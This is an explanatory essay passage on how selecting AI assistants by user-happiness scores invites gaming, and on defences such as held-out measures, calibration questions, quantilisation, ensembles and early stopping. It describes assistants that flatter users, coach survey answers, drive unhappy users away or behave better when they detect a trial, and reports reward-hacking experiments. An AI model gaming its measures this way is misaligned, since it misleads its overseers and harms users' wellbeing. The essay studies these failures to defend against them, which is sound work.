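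Doctors could plausibly raise their ratings by prescribing antibiotics, even when the drugs won't help. Most coughs and colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied ratings of online doctors' appointments for such infections. About nine in ten patients who got an antibiotic gave their doctor five stars, compared with about seven in ten who got no prescription. Judging these doctors on ratings alone would favour those who prescribe more antibiotics. But some patients who got antibiotics may have had illnesses that were easier to treat, and patients who got another kind of medicine were also fairly satisfied.

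Medicare's original patient survey asked how often patients' pain was well controlled and whether staff did everything they could to help with it. Critics feared that these questions would lead hospitals to prescribe more opioids. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared hospitals in Michigan and found no link between the amount of opioids they prescribed after surgery and their patients' answers about pain. Medicare nevertheless dropped the pain questions from its payment formula from the 2018 financial year. It said it knew of no studies showing that the questions increased prescribing, but wanted to be cautious during an epidemic of opioid misuse.

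Studies have linked higher patient satisfaction to both better and worse health outcomes. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton and colleagues followed nearly 52,000 American adults who had rated their doctors. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter, were more likely to be hospitalised and had a 26% higher risk of death over the following years. The researchers adjusted for initial health, but people with serious illnesses that the data didn't fully capture may see their doctors more and come to like them.

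Studies of hospitals have linked higher patient satisfaction to better outcomes. Boulding and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, even among hospitals that followed clinical guidelines equally well. Glickman and colleagues (2010) found that hospitals with more satisfied heart attack patients also had fewer deaths. Good communication could explain both results, because patients who understand their treatment are more likely to follow it. Well-run hospitals may also be better at both treating patients and satisfying them.

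These findings are compatible. Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients, most of whom were rating ordinary doctors' appointments. The other two studies compared hospitals, where no single patient's request decides the average score. Satisfaction scores could be a useful sign of good care across hospitals and still reward a doctor for writing an unnecessary prescription.

None of the three studies tests what happens when money depends on the survey. Papanicolas and colleagues (2017) came closer by comparing hospitals in the payment programme with hospitals exempt from it. They found that patients' ratings had improved modestly since 2008, but found no evidence that the payments caused the improvement. If the payments barely changed the scores, they probably didn't cause much gaming either. Larger payments could have a different effect.

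### Finding the cause of a higher score

Suppose a government starts ranking its offices by satisfaction, and one office's score rises from 80% to 90%. The same rise could have happened because the service improved, because staff steered pleased customers to the voting screen, or because the office moved its most complicated cases elsewhere and its remaining customers had less to complain about.

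A held-out measure, one that nobody uses to train or choose the competitors, can help show whether a rising score reflects a real change in satisfaction. Researchers could phone a random sample of the office's customers before and after the ranking begins, without giving managers the results for each office. If 70% were satisfied before and 80% afterwards, the change is probably real. If the figure stayed at 70%, something else raised the score. If the researchers also recorded what each customer had come for, they could see whether the complicated cases had moved.

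Even if a held-out measure improves, the ranking may not be the cause. A new computer system might have shortened the queues that year. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare ranked offices with similar unranked ones, preferably with the ranked offices chosen at random. Medicare introduced its payments across most of the country at once, which left mainly small rural hospitals and other special cases for comparison.

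A measure used as an independent check can also become a target. Readmissions and deaths were a fairly independent check on patient satisfaction when Boulding and Glickman studied them. Medicare now penalises hospitals for excess readmissions, and death rates count towards the same performance score as the patient survey. Hospitals have a reason to improve these figures too, and could do so by admitting healthier patients.

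OpenAI is better placed than a government or a hospital to find out what rewarding approval does, because it already assigns users to different versions of ChatGPT at random. It could train two versions that differ only in whether thumbs-up ratings count as a reward, as researchers have done on a small scale with simulated users. It would then have to let people use them for several months and ask an outside team to measure the users' wellbeing. The team would also have to survey people who stopped using ChatGPT, since they may include both those it helped most and those it harmed.

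## Measuring happiness in ways competitors can influence less

In the example contest, each assistant surveys its own users and reports their answers, so it controls when people answer, who answers and what the developer sees. The developer can remove all three kinds of control by having someone else run the survey. Other changes to the survey can reduce the effects of luck and short-lived moods. Stopping an assistant from changing people's standards is much harder. Nearly every improvement also makes the contest slower or more expensive.

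### Comparison groups and people who leave

The example contest already assigns people to assistants at random, so an assistant can't win by attracting cheerful customers. But the developer learns only which assistant scored highest, and all of them may be useless. To check whether they are, the developer needs a comparison group, also chosen at random, that gets no new assistant. If this group and the winner's users both average 7.2, the winner has probably achieved nothing.

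Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a contest much like this for social media algorithms (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Researchers submitted ways of ranking posts. Three won a place in the trial, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension then changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group that saw the platforms' usual rankings.

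Together, the five algorithms slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by 0.03 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People spent slightly more time on X, slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and reported slightly fewer positive experiences. A contest scored on time spent would have favoured the new algorithms on X and the existing ones on Facebook and Reddit. The experiment needed a control group because the election could have changed everyone's mood.

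Random groups stay comparable only if the survey counts everyone assigned to them, including those who leave. Suppose an assistant is assigned 1,000 people whose happiness would average 7.0. It irritates the 200 unhappiest, who average 4.0, until they quit. The remaining 800 average 7.75, so the assistant gains 0.75 points without making anyone happier. If the survey also reaches the people who quit, the average is still 7.0.

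Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues analysed only those who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey. They found no sign that dropout differed between groups, but entrants had a reason to avoid causing it, because the Center for Human-Compatible AI had warned them in its call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), not to make people want to leave the experiment. If assistants competed to have the happiest users, however, ignoring people who quit in the first week would reward an assistant for driving unhappy people away quickly.

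Some people won't answer however hard the survey team tries. If 10% don't respond and the rest average 7.2, the true average could be from 6.5 to 7.5. That range is five times as wide as the 0.2 difference between X, the more helpful assistant in the earlier example, and Y, the gaming one. The extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that it is worth paying people to answer even after they have stopped using the assistant.

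### Outside surveys and later follow-up

An independent body that surveys people outside the product can stop an assistant from dropping low answers or surveying only grateful users. If the body contacts people on random days, the assistant can't time a compliment to come just before the survey.

The assistant could still coach its users, for instance by mentioning that someone may call and reminding them how well their month has gone. The survey body can make this harder by keeping the dates secret and checking a sample of conversations for coaching. Nobody appears to have tested how much gaming these precautions prevent when assistants have a strong incentive to raise their scores.

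Waiting several weeks to survey people excludes brief lifts in mood, like the one people got from talking about hobbies in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. But it gives people more time to drop out, and other events in their lives add noise to the results. Waiting also doesn't exclude gaming with lasting effects. An assistant that has convinced its users they owe their happiness to it may do just as well in a survey three months later. Surveying people at several points would at least show whether an early advantage fades.

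### Several measures instead of one question

Adding measures helps when a single question leaves something out. In *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (2019), the economists Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball responded to a proposal that governments should make wellbeing their goal. They want governments to collect wellbeing data and study what improves wellbeing, but they argue that the data are not yet reliable enough to be a primary means of judging policies.

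Their main objection is that one question about happiness or life satisfaction doesn't capture everything people care about. Their benchmark is what people would choose for themselves if fully informed and thinking clearly. In one of their studies, people imagined choosing between options such as a job with higher pay and a job that left more time for sleep. They said which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The answers often differed, partly because people also cared about things like purpose, control over their lives and their family's happiness.

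Another study surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The rankings showed how much of one feature, such as prestige, students would give up for another. The students' predictions of their own happiness implied trade-offs that typically differed by 60% or more from those in their rankings.

People were also more likely to choose a higher income than to expect it to make them happier. An assistant selected on happiness scores might therefore give them less help with money and careers than they want. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a post on Kimball's blog Supply Side Liberal, includes a passage cut from the paper that makes this point about governments. If a question gives too little weight to something people value, even a well-meaning government that maximises the answers will spend too little on it.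 The question then becomes a worse guide to wellbeing over time.

Benjamin and his co-authors prefer an index of many questions, weighted by the trade-offs people say they would make. For one person, it is

index = *m*₁*w*₁ + *m*₂*w*₂ + …,

where each *w* is the person's answer about one part of life and each *m* is how much they value one more point of it. Suppose someone values a point of health twice as much as a point of happiness. An assistant that raises health by 0.6 points adds 1.2 to the index, and one that raises happiness by a full point adds only 1.0. The weights are reliable only for small changes, since a person in good health may care less about a further improvement.

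The index reduces neglect of whatever it includes, but it requires long surveys. The economists started with a list of over 100 possible survey questions, expanded it to more than 2,000 aspects of wellbeing, and then proposed ways to shorten it. An assistant could also influence the weights, for example by persuading people that their health doesn't matter much. The developer can prevent this by fixing the weights before the contest, as Hibbard did with people's values.

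Asking users more questions does little to reduce the effect of flattery if flattery raises every answer. Suppose compliments add 0.3 to each of five self-reports. The average is then 0.3 too high, and adding a friend's report that the compliments don't affect only reduces the error to 0.25. The friend's report is more useful kept separate, because the developer can then see when users say they are doing better but their friends disagree.

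Records of behaviour, such as how often people meet others, are another possible check. But assistants can game these too, for instance by suggesting pointless outings, and collecting the records intrudes on people's privacy. Reports from friends are also limited, because friends see only part of a person's life.

### When people use the scale differently

A person's happiness rating can rise from 6 to 8 without any change in how they feel. Someone who used to save 8 for their best days may start using it for ordinary ones, perhaps because an assistant keeps describing ordinary days as wonderful. This differs from lowering people's expectations until they really are happier with less.

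*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to detect such differences. About 3,350 online workers answered "calibration questions", which should have the same answer for everyone. For example, they rated how dark each of several grey circles was from 0 to 100. People who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, which suggests that some people simply use higher numbers.

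The researchers describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The shifter is how far a person's answers are above or below other people's, and the stretcher is how widely the person's answers are spread. Two calibration questions are enough to estimate both numbers, though more questions give a better estimate.

Suppose the comparison group rates two circles at 3 and 7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rates its happiness at 6. An assistant's users rate the same circles at 4 and 9 and their happiness at 7.75, which is 1.75 points higher. But 6 is three-quarters of the way from 3 to 7, and 7.75 is three-quarters of the way from 4 to 9, so after correction the two groups are equally happy.

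The method worked well when the researchers checked it against facts. People rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. The standardised relationship between the two answers, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction, and for weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

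Random assignment makes groups use the scale in similar ways at the start, but it can't stop an assistant from later changing how its users answer, so the developer has to repeat the calibration questions in every survey. People's use of the scale also changes for other reasons. Over about seven weeks, 55% of the variation in the shifter persisted, compared with 89% for the stretcher.

The researchers estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in how people use scales is common to ratings of different subjects, so the grey circles can't reveal every change. If an assistant changed only how people rate their happiness, their ratings of the circles would stay the same. Rating the happiness of a person in a short story would be closer to rating one's own, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives, so an assistant might influence those ratings as well.

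Changes in how people use the scale also make long follow-ups harder to interpret. After a major event such as winning the lottery or becoming disabled, people's reported happiness tends to move partway back to its earlier level. They may have adapted, or they may now mean something different by a 7. Without calibration, a developer could mistake this change in meaning for a benefit that has faded.

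A related problem is that the step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale may not represent the same change in wellbeing as the step from 8 to 9. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers, allowing for mildly uneven steps. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but comparisons of effect sizes were unreliable. A developer can therefore be more confident that an assistant helps than that it helps twice as much as another.

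### Held-out measures

A held-out measure plays no part in the contest, so selection has not favoured assistants that do well on it by mistake. In the earlier contest with a harmful trick, the winner scored about 7 points above average but did almost a point less good than average. A second measure that the trick didn't affect would reveal this.

The second measure has to be a different kind of measure from the first. OpenAI's user trial in April 2025 tested for approval again. Getting a report from a user's friend, or asking users later whether they felt lonely, would have been more likely to reveal the flattery.

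A held-out measure becomes less useful each time the developer acts on it. Suppose ten finalists are equally good, and the measure's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the developer picks the one with the best result, that result will on average be 0.15 points too high. Over many rounds, the contest will also favour any trick that raises the held-out measure. An independent body can slow this by keeping the questions secret, telling the developer only whether an assistant passed, and replacing the questions from time to time.

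### Secret scoring rules

A developer could keep assistants from concentrating on one measure of happiness by hiding how much each measure counts, just as teachers keep exam questions secret so that students study the whole course. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this works.

In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the pay rule is public, the employer cannot get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. Under the secret rule, pay is either

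α + β*x*₁ + *k*β*x*₂ or α + β*x*₂ + *k*β*x*₁,

where α is fixed pay, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured results on the two tasks, β is the reward per unit and *k*, which is less than 1, reduces the reward for one task. The employer commits to choosing between the formulas at random, and the worker doesn't know which will apply. A worker who dislikes risk will then divide effort more evenly.

Suppose a company has ten weeks to improve its assistant. Each week, it can add either 1.1 points to a mood score or 1 point to a friendship score. A coin toss will decide which score counts for 80% of the result and which for 20%. The table shows the results of three strategies.

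| Strategy | Mood counts 80% | Friendship counts 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on mood | 8.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Half on each | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.25 |
| All on friendship | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

A cautious company would split its time to avoid the risk of scoring 2.2. A company that cares only about its average score would spend all its time on mood, as it would if the two scores openly counted equally.

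Ederer and colleagues prove that a public rule is better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker is too comfortable with risk to balance the tasks, or if the employer has little need for the tasks to be balanced. A secret rule works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, and the measures have little error.

Secret weights can fail when a contest keeps only the top scorer, because such a contest favours risky strategies. In the table, one of the specialised assistants wins whichever way the coin falls, and the balanced one loses. If the developer instead copies assistants in proportion to their scores and tosses the coin again each round, the balanced assistant does best. Over two rounds, one with each coin result, its copies multiply by 5.4 × 5.1, or about 28, compared with 8.8 × 2.2, or about 19, for the mood specialist.

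Secret weights discourage competitors from neglecting any of the measures, but an assistant could still raise all of them at once by flattering people. If the weights stay the same from round to round, competitors may also work them out from their results.

### Training assistants for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want developers to change what they train assistants to do, as well as how they judge the finished versions. They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Users would decide whether the assistant just carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

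Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Some questions would come from established questionnaires on life satisfaction, and others would be about a decision the user had discussed, such as whether they regretted it. At first, companies would use the answers only to evaluate assistants. They would train on the answers only after validating them. Companies would also repeat the tests after major updates and disclose what each mode aims to achieve.

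Training on such answers is difficult because they are few and arrive late. Suppose a user keeps asking whether a romantic interest still cares. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks could keep the user from facing the truth. If the user later regrets the delay, the developer doesn't know which of perhaps 40 replies to change. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

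The answers are also noisy. If happiness scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a new habit raises them by 0.1 points, a developer would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. By contrast, users can give a thumbs-up rating after every reply.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get more from the feedback. The least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to see another person's point of view. Developers would have to check that this behaviour helps, and an assistant could learn to produce the right phrases mechanically. A more demanding method is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, but assistants might then find conversations that the model overrates. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations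 by how people felt later. This avoids judging individual replies, but requires many follow-up answers.

They consider the objection that long-term data will be too noisy and intrusive to train on. They reply that companies already train on engagement and other quick signals, which can also affect people's lives without anyone checking. This is a good argument for collecting follow-up answers, but it doesn't show that the answers would remain reliable under training. A company that trains on them also needs a different measure that it keeps out of training. The proposal hasn't been tested in a trial yet, and people who choose a challenging coach may respond differently from those who don't.

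### What wellbeing benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks give results much faster, but the main ones judge what models write and don't measure users' wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, money and faith. Some questions have correct answers, including some from professional licensing exams. Language models playing experts judged the replies to the rest. The highest score was 72 out of 100.

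The benchmark combines the seven areas with a geometric mean, which penalises a very low score in any of them. A model with 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would get 66, compared with 79 for an ordinary average. This discourages neglecting any one area, but a model could still improve its score by learning what the judges like.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests longer exchanges. Models held six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and another model judged the results. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports on 48,540 conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 69% of the relevant tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging people to keep talking in only 1.7%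 of tests.

The judge was fairly reliable, matching the majority of an outside expert panel in 83% of cases, although the experts often disagreed with one another. MIT Media Lab says that the scores do not directly measure effects on users, and that the tests deliberately put models under pressure, so they don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

HumaneBench also tests models' behaviour. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into harmful or manipulative replies. Such tests can help a developer reject bad assistants before anyone uses them. But choosing the winner by benchmark score would make the assistants compete for the judge's approval. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* criticises AI evaluation in general for focusing on models and paying too little attention to how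 people and society interact with them.

### A protocol for the example contest

A developer with 100 assistants could combine these methods as follows:

1. Test all 100 in simulated conversations and reject any that behave harmfully. Have experts choose four finalists from the rest.
2. Have an independent body recruit 7,500 people and randomly assign 1,500 to each finalist. The other 1,500 carry on as before.
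3. Survey everyone before the trial and again after one and three months, including those who have stopped using their assistant. Ask about happiness on random days, away from the product, and include calibration questions each time.
4. Have the independent body also collect reports from friends and information about loneliness and time spent with other people. Keep these out of the score.
5. Rank the finalists by their corrected happiness scores at three months. Reject any whose users do clearly worse than the comparison group on the held-out measures.
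6. Keep a few of the held-out questions for a final check on the winner with new people.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that recruiting and paying 1,500 people for a four-month trial would cost about $50,000. At that price, the five groups would cost about $250,000, not including friends' reports or the final check. Testing all 100 assistants this way would cost about $5 million.

With 1,500 people per group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If happiness scores have a standard deviation of 2, that equals 0.2 points, the difference between X and Y. Choosing the better of two is easier than showing that they differ, so X would outscore Y more than 99% of the time if everyone answered and Y had no way to game the survey. If only half the people answered, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise to about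 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial could still miss serious harm to a few people. In the earlier example, where 2% of users lose one standard deviation of wellbeing, detecting the change in the average would take about 39,000 people per group, at a cost of about $1.3 million each. It would be better to spend the money on looking for people whose wellbeing fell sharply and having clinicians review their conversations. The trial also takes three months, so if a company revises its assistant every few weeks, the winning version may be out of date when the results arrive.

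Some gaming would also remain possible. An assistant that recognised people in the trial could behave better with them than with other users. Another could win on the happiness question by teaching people to expect little from life. They really would feel happier, and the calibration questions would correctly show no change in how they used the scale. The developer could ask people before the trial what kind of life they want and compare this with how they live afterwards, but would still have to decide whether a change in people's standards was an improvement.

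## Limiting how much the score decides

Even a careful survey leaves errors that an assistant can exploit. A developer can limit the damage by giving the score less influence, for example by choosing at random among high scorers or ending the contest early. These methods usually give worse results when no assistant is gaming the score. They also tend to require information the developer may not have, such as how common gaming is.

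### A lottery among high scorers

A developer could pick an assistant at random from the top 100 scorers out of 1,000, instead of keeping the top scorer. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), proposed a rule like this, which she called quantilisation, for AI systems that choose between actions. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the system starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from, say, the top 10%.

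In the earlier contest, ten of the 1,000 assistants had a trick that added 5 to their score and lowered happiness by 2. The top scorer was nearly always a trickster, and its T averaged about −0.9. The lottery does better:

- Nearly all ten tricksters reach the top 100, because their scores average 5. The best-scoring 90 of the 990 honest assistants take the other places.
- The top 9% of a normal distribution averages 1.80 standard deviations above the mean. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so these 90 score about 2.55. Half of that is real, which gives an average T of 1.27.
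- The tricksters' T averages about −2.
- A random pick therefore has an average T of 0.9 × 1.27 + 0.1 × (−2), or about 0.9.

If no system games the measure, the top 100 score about 2.48 on average, so a random pick from them has a T of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer. Relative to choosing the top scorer, the lottery gains about 1.9 in T when the tricksters are present and loses about 1.1 when they are not. The lottery is the better choice if the developer thinks the chance that the tricksters are present is more than about 36%.

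The size of the draw matters too.

| Drawn at random from | Average T, no tricks | Average T, ten harmful tricksters |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer only | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Top 10 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| Top 20 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Top 50 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Top 100 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Top 200 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Choosing at random from the ten highest-scoring systems hardly helps, because most of those ten game the measure. The pool has to be several times larger than the number of systems that game it.

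Taylor proved a general limit on the harm. Drawing at random from the top 10% raises any assistant's chance of being picked at most tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of a random pick from the whole field. Here a random pick has an expected harm of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the lottery has about 0.2. The limit holds however many points the trick adds. The essay *when to use quantilization* adds that quantilising achieves the highest expected score of any rule that keeps to such a limit.

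The guarantee is weak if many assistants in the pool are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. If 100 of the 1,000 assistants have the harmful trick, they take about 90 of the top 100 places, and the lottery's average T is −1.5. Choosing the top scorer would then be better than the lottery, with a T of about −0.2, because the best of the 100 assistants with the trick is fairly helpful apart from it.

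A contest can easily fill the pool with tricksters. An honest assistant has a 9% chance of reaching the top 100 and a trickster has a 99% chance, so competitors still gain by adopting the trick. Tricksters also spread if the developer replaces the whole field with copies of the top 100 after each round, growing from 1% of the field to 10% after one round and about 80% after two. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. To repeat the lottery, a developer would have to draw each time from assistants that earlier scores had not shaped.

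### Weighting the draw by score

A developer can also let every assistant into the draw but give high scorers a better chance. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a rule like this for choosing between a chatbot's possible replies. Each reply's chance is proportional to

e^(λ × score).

When λ is 0 the draw is purely random, and when λ is very large the top scorer always wins. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, the target has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so if it rises and then falls, it has only one peak.

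In one experiment, they altered the scores of 60,000 replies so that, among the top 5%, higher scores went with lower target values. With about 50 or more replies to choose from, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more of the target than always taking the top-scoring reply. But their method for finding the best λ needs a sample of replies whose true value is known.

Weighting by raw scores can give very high ones too much influence. In the contest with ten harmful tricksters, a trickster is picked about 11% of the time when λ is 0.5, much like the draw from the top 100, but the average T is only 0.3. With λ at 1, a trickster is picked about half the time. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles first, which prevents a very high score from dominating.

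A test on robots found modest benefits. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built errors into a simulator, then used it to score 75 possible movements at each step. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. The table shows the results for three kinds of error.

| Error in the simulator | Always taking the top scorer | Best weighted draw |
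|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts, and the table shows the best of several settings, so some of the improvement may be luck. No single setting was best for every kind of error. The robots pursued physical goals, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for happiness ratings.

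### Pass marks

With a pass mark, a developer keeps every assistant that scores above a fixed standard and treats them all equally. An assistant that passes comfortably then gains nothing from gaming the measure, but one just below the mark could gain a lot.

A low pass mark slows the spread of tricks but also selects only weakly for real helpfulness. Suppose all tricksters and 90% of honest assistants pass, and the developer copies the survivors equally. The number of tricksters per honest assistant then grows by about 11% a round, so tricksters need at least 44 rounds to go from 1% of the field to half. The honest assistants' average T rises by only about 0.14 in the first round.

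*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a system that explores every situation it can reach, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. The system's long-run loss is close to zero, but as with quantilisation, this result depends on only a small fraction of situations giving a false reward.

A pass mark gives less protection if the developer then picks the highest scorer among those that pass. Khattar and colleagues tested this by discarding every movement that the simulator predicted would be unsafe and choosing the most productive of the rest. This method chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. The larger search found more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted would be safe. Similarly, a developer who screens out assistants that seem harmful and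 then keeps the one with the happiest users may keep a harmful one that the screening missed.

### Stopping early

A developer can also limit optimisation by stopping before the score reaches its maximum. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop if the developer knows roughly how far apart the score and the target can be. They measure this difference as an angle, where 0 degrees means the score and the target rank all behaviour identically and 90 degrees means they are unrelated.

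The rule compares how much the score rises with how much the system's behaviour changes. Early in training the score usually rises quickly. Later, the same rise takes a much larger change in behaviour, which may reduce the target. If the score is scaled so that its fastest possible rise is 1 per unit of change, training should stop when the rise per unit of change falls below the sine of the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the score and the target.

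We can apply the rule to Neth's example, in which value is happiness plus beauty and the machine measures only happiness. The angle between happiness alone and an equal mix of the two is 45 degrees, whose sine is 0.71. Starting from (3, 3), the machine can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, and happiness rises by 1 per unit of change. Going further reduces beauty and raises happiness by only 0.55 per unit. Because 0.55 is below 0.71, the rule stops the machine at 3.58, where the total value is 6.58, the highest on its path. But if the developer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 10 degrees, the machine continues to about (4.1, 1.6), where the total is 5.7, below the starting value of 6.

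Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a system has to cross. Without the rule, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average the system lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type of world. It lost this much because the rule protects against a fall in every target within the angle, so it often stops when the actual target would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential.

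A developer who underestimates the angle may get no protection at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement. For a happiness contest, this would mean comparing scores with results from a long trial, but the angle might still differ for assistants unlike those in the trial.

### Requiring good results on several measures

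If a trick inflates one measure but not another, a developer can catch it by requiring good results on both. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons between chatbot replies. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

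Suppose a flattering reply scores 9, 9 and 5 on three measures and an honest one scores 7 on all of them. The flattering reply has the higher average, at 7.7, but the honest one has the higher minimum. Penalising disagreement between the measures by subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the honest reply, which stays at 7 while the flattering one falls to 5.9.

Coste and colleagues used the score from a much larger reward model as the target. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 replies, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty kept the target score from falling. Ensembles improved the final result by about 30% compared with a single reward model, or by about 75% when a quarter of the training comparisons were mislabelled. When the researchers trained the chatbot itself, ensembles alone only reduced the fall in the target score, but adding a small penalty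 for moving away from the original chatbot eliminated it.

Several measures help less if they make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than two. In an audit of real language-model judges, four were worth about 1.5.

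Comparing the measures with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. If five measures all give an assistant 8, its users' true happiness may be 8, or it may be 6 and all five measures may be 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the developer needs evidence other than the scores.

Their own test found a small benefit from combining judges. Judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Five judges together chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and they overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a simple average.

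Other recent work also finds that ensembles have limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that with enough unbiased reward models, the result approaches what training on the target itself would achieve. But it warns that models built from the same base tend to share flawed preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators became more accurate at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its scores from the evaluators kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when all the judges doubt a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse to give it. Similarly, AI systems competing to maximise happiness could learn to withhold uncomfortable but useful advice if every judge marked it down.

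### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A measure is most reliable for behaviour like that on which people have already checked it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They start with a trusted way of behaving, under which the score and the target have a correlation of r. If D measures how far the new behaviour departs from it, and gains are in standard deviations, then

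gain in target ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r.

The developer can therefore raise the score while penalising departures from trusted behaviour. The better the score tracks the target, the smaller the penalty needs to be.

The bound also applies to a lottery, if the trusted behaviour is to pick any assistant at random. D is 1 for a draw from the top half, 9 for a draw from the top tenth and 999 for always taking the best of 1,000. In the contest without tricks, r is 0.71. A draw from the top half raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations, which guarantees a gain in T of at least 0.13. The actual gain is 0.56. For a draw from the top tenth, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.5, although the actual gain is 1.2. The guarantees are well below the actual gains because the bound allows for the worst possible errors.

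Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach on five simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars were supposed to reduce commuting times but were rewarded for average speed. They learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway, so that traffic already on it moved faster while other drivers waited indefinitely. In another, a robot that watered tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered. The table shows results on the target, with higher numbers better.

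| Task | Trusted behaviour | Maximising the score alone | Score with a penalty for departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
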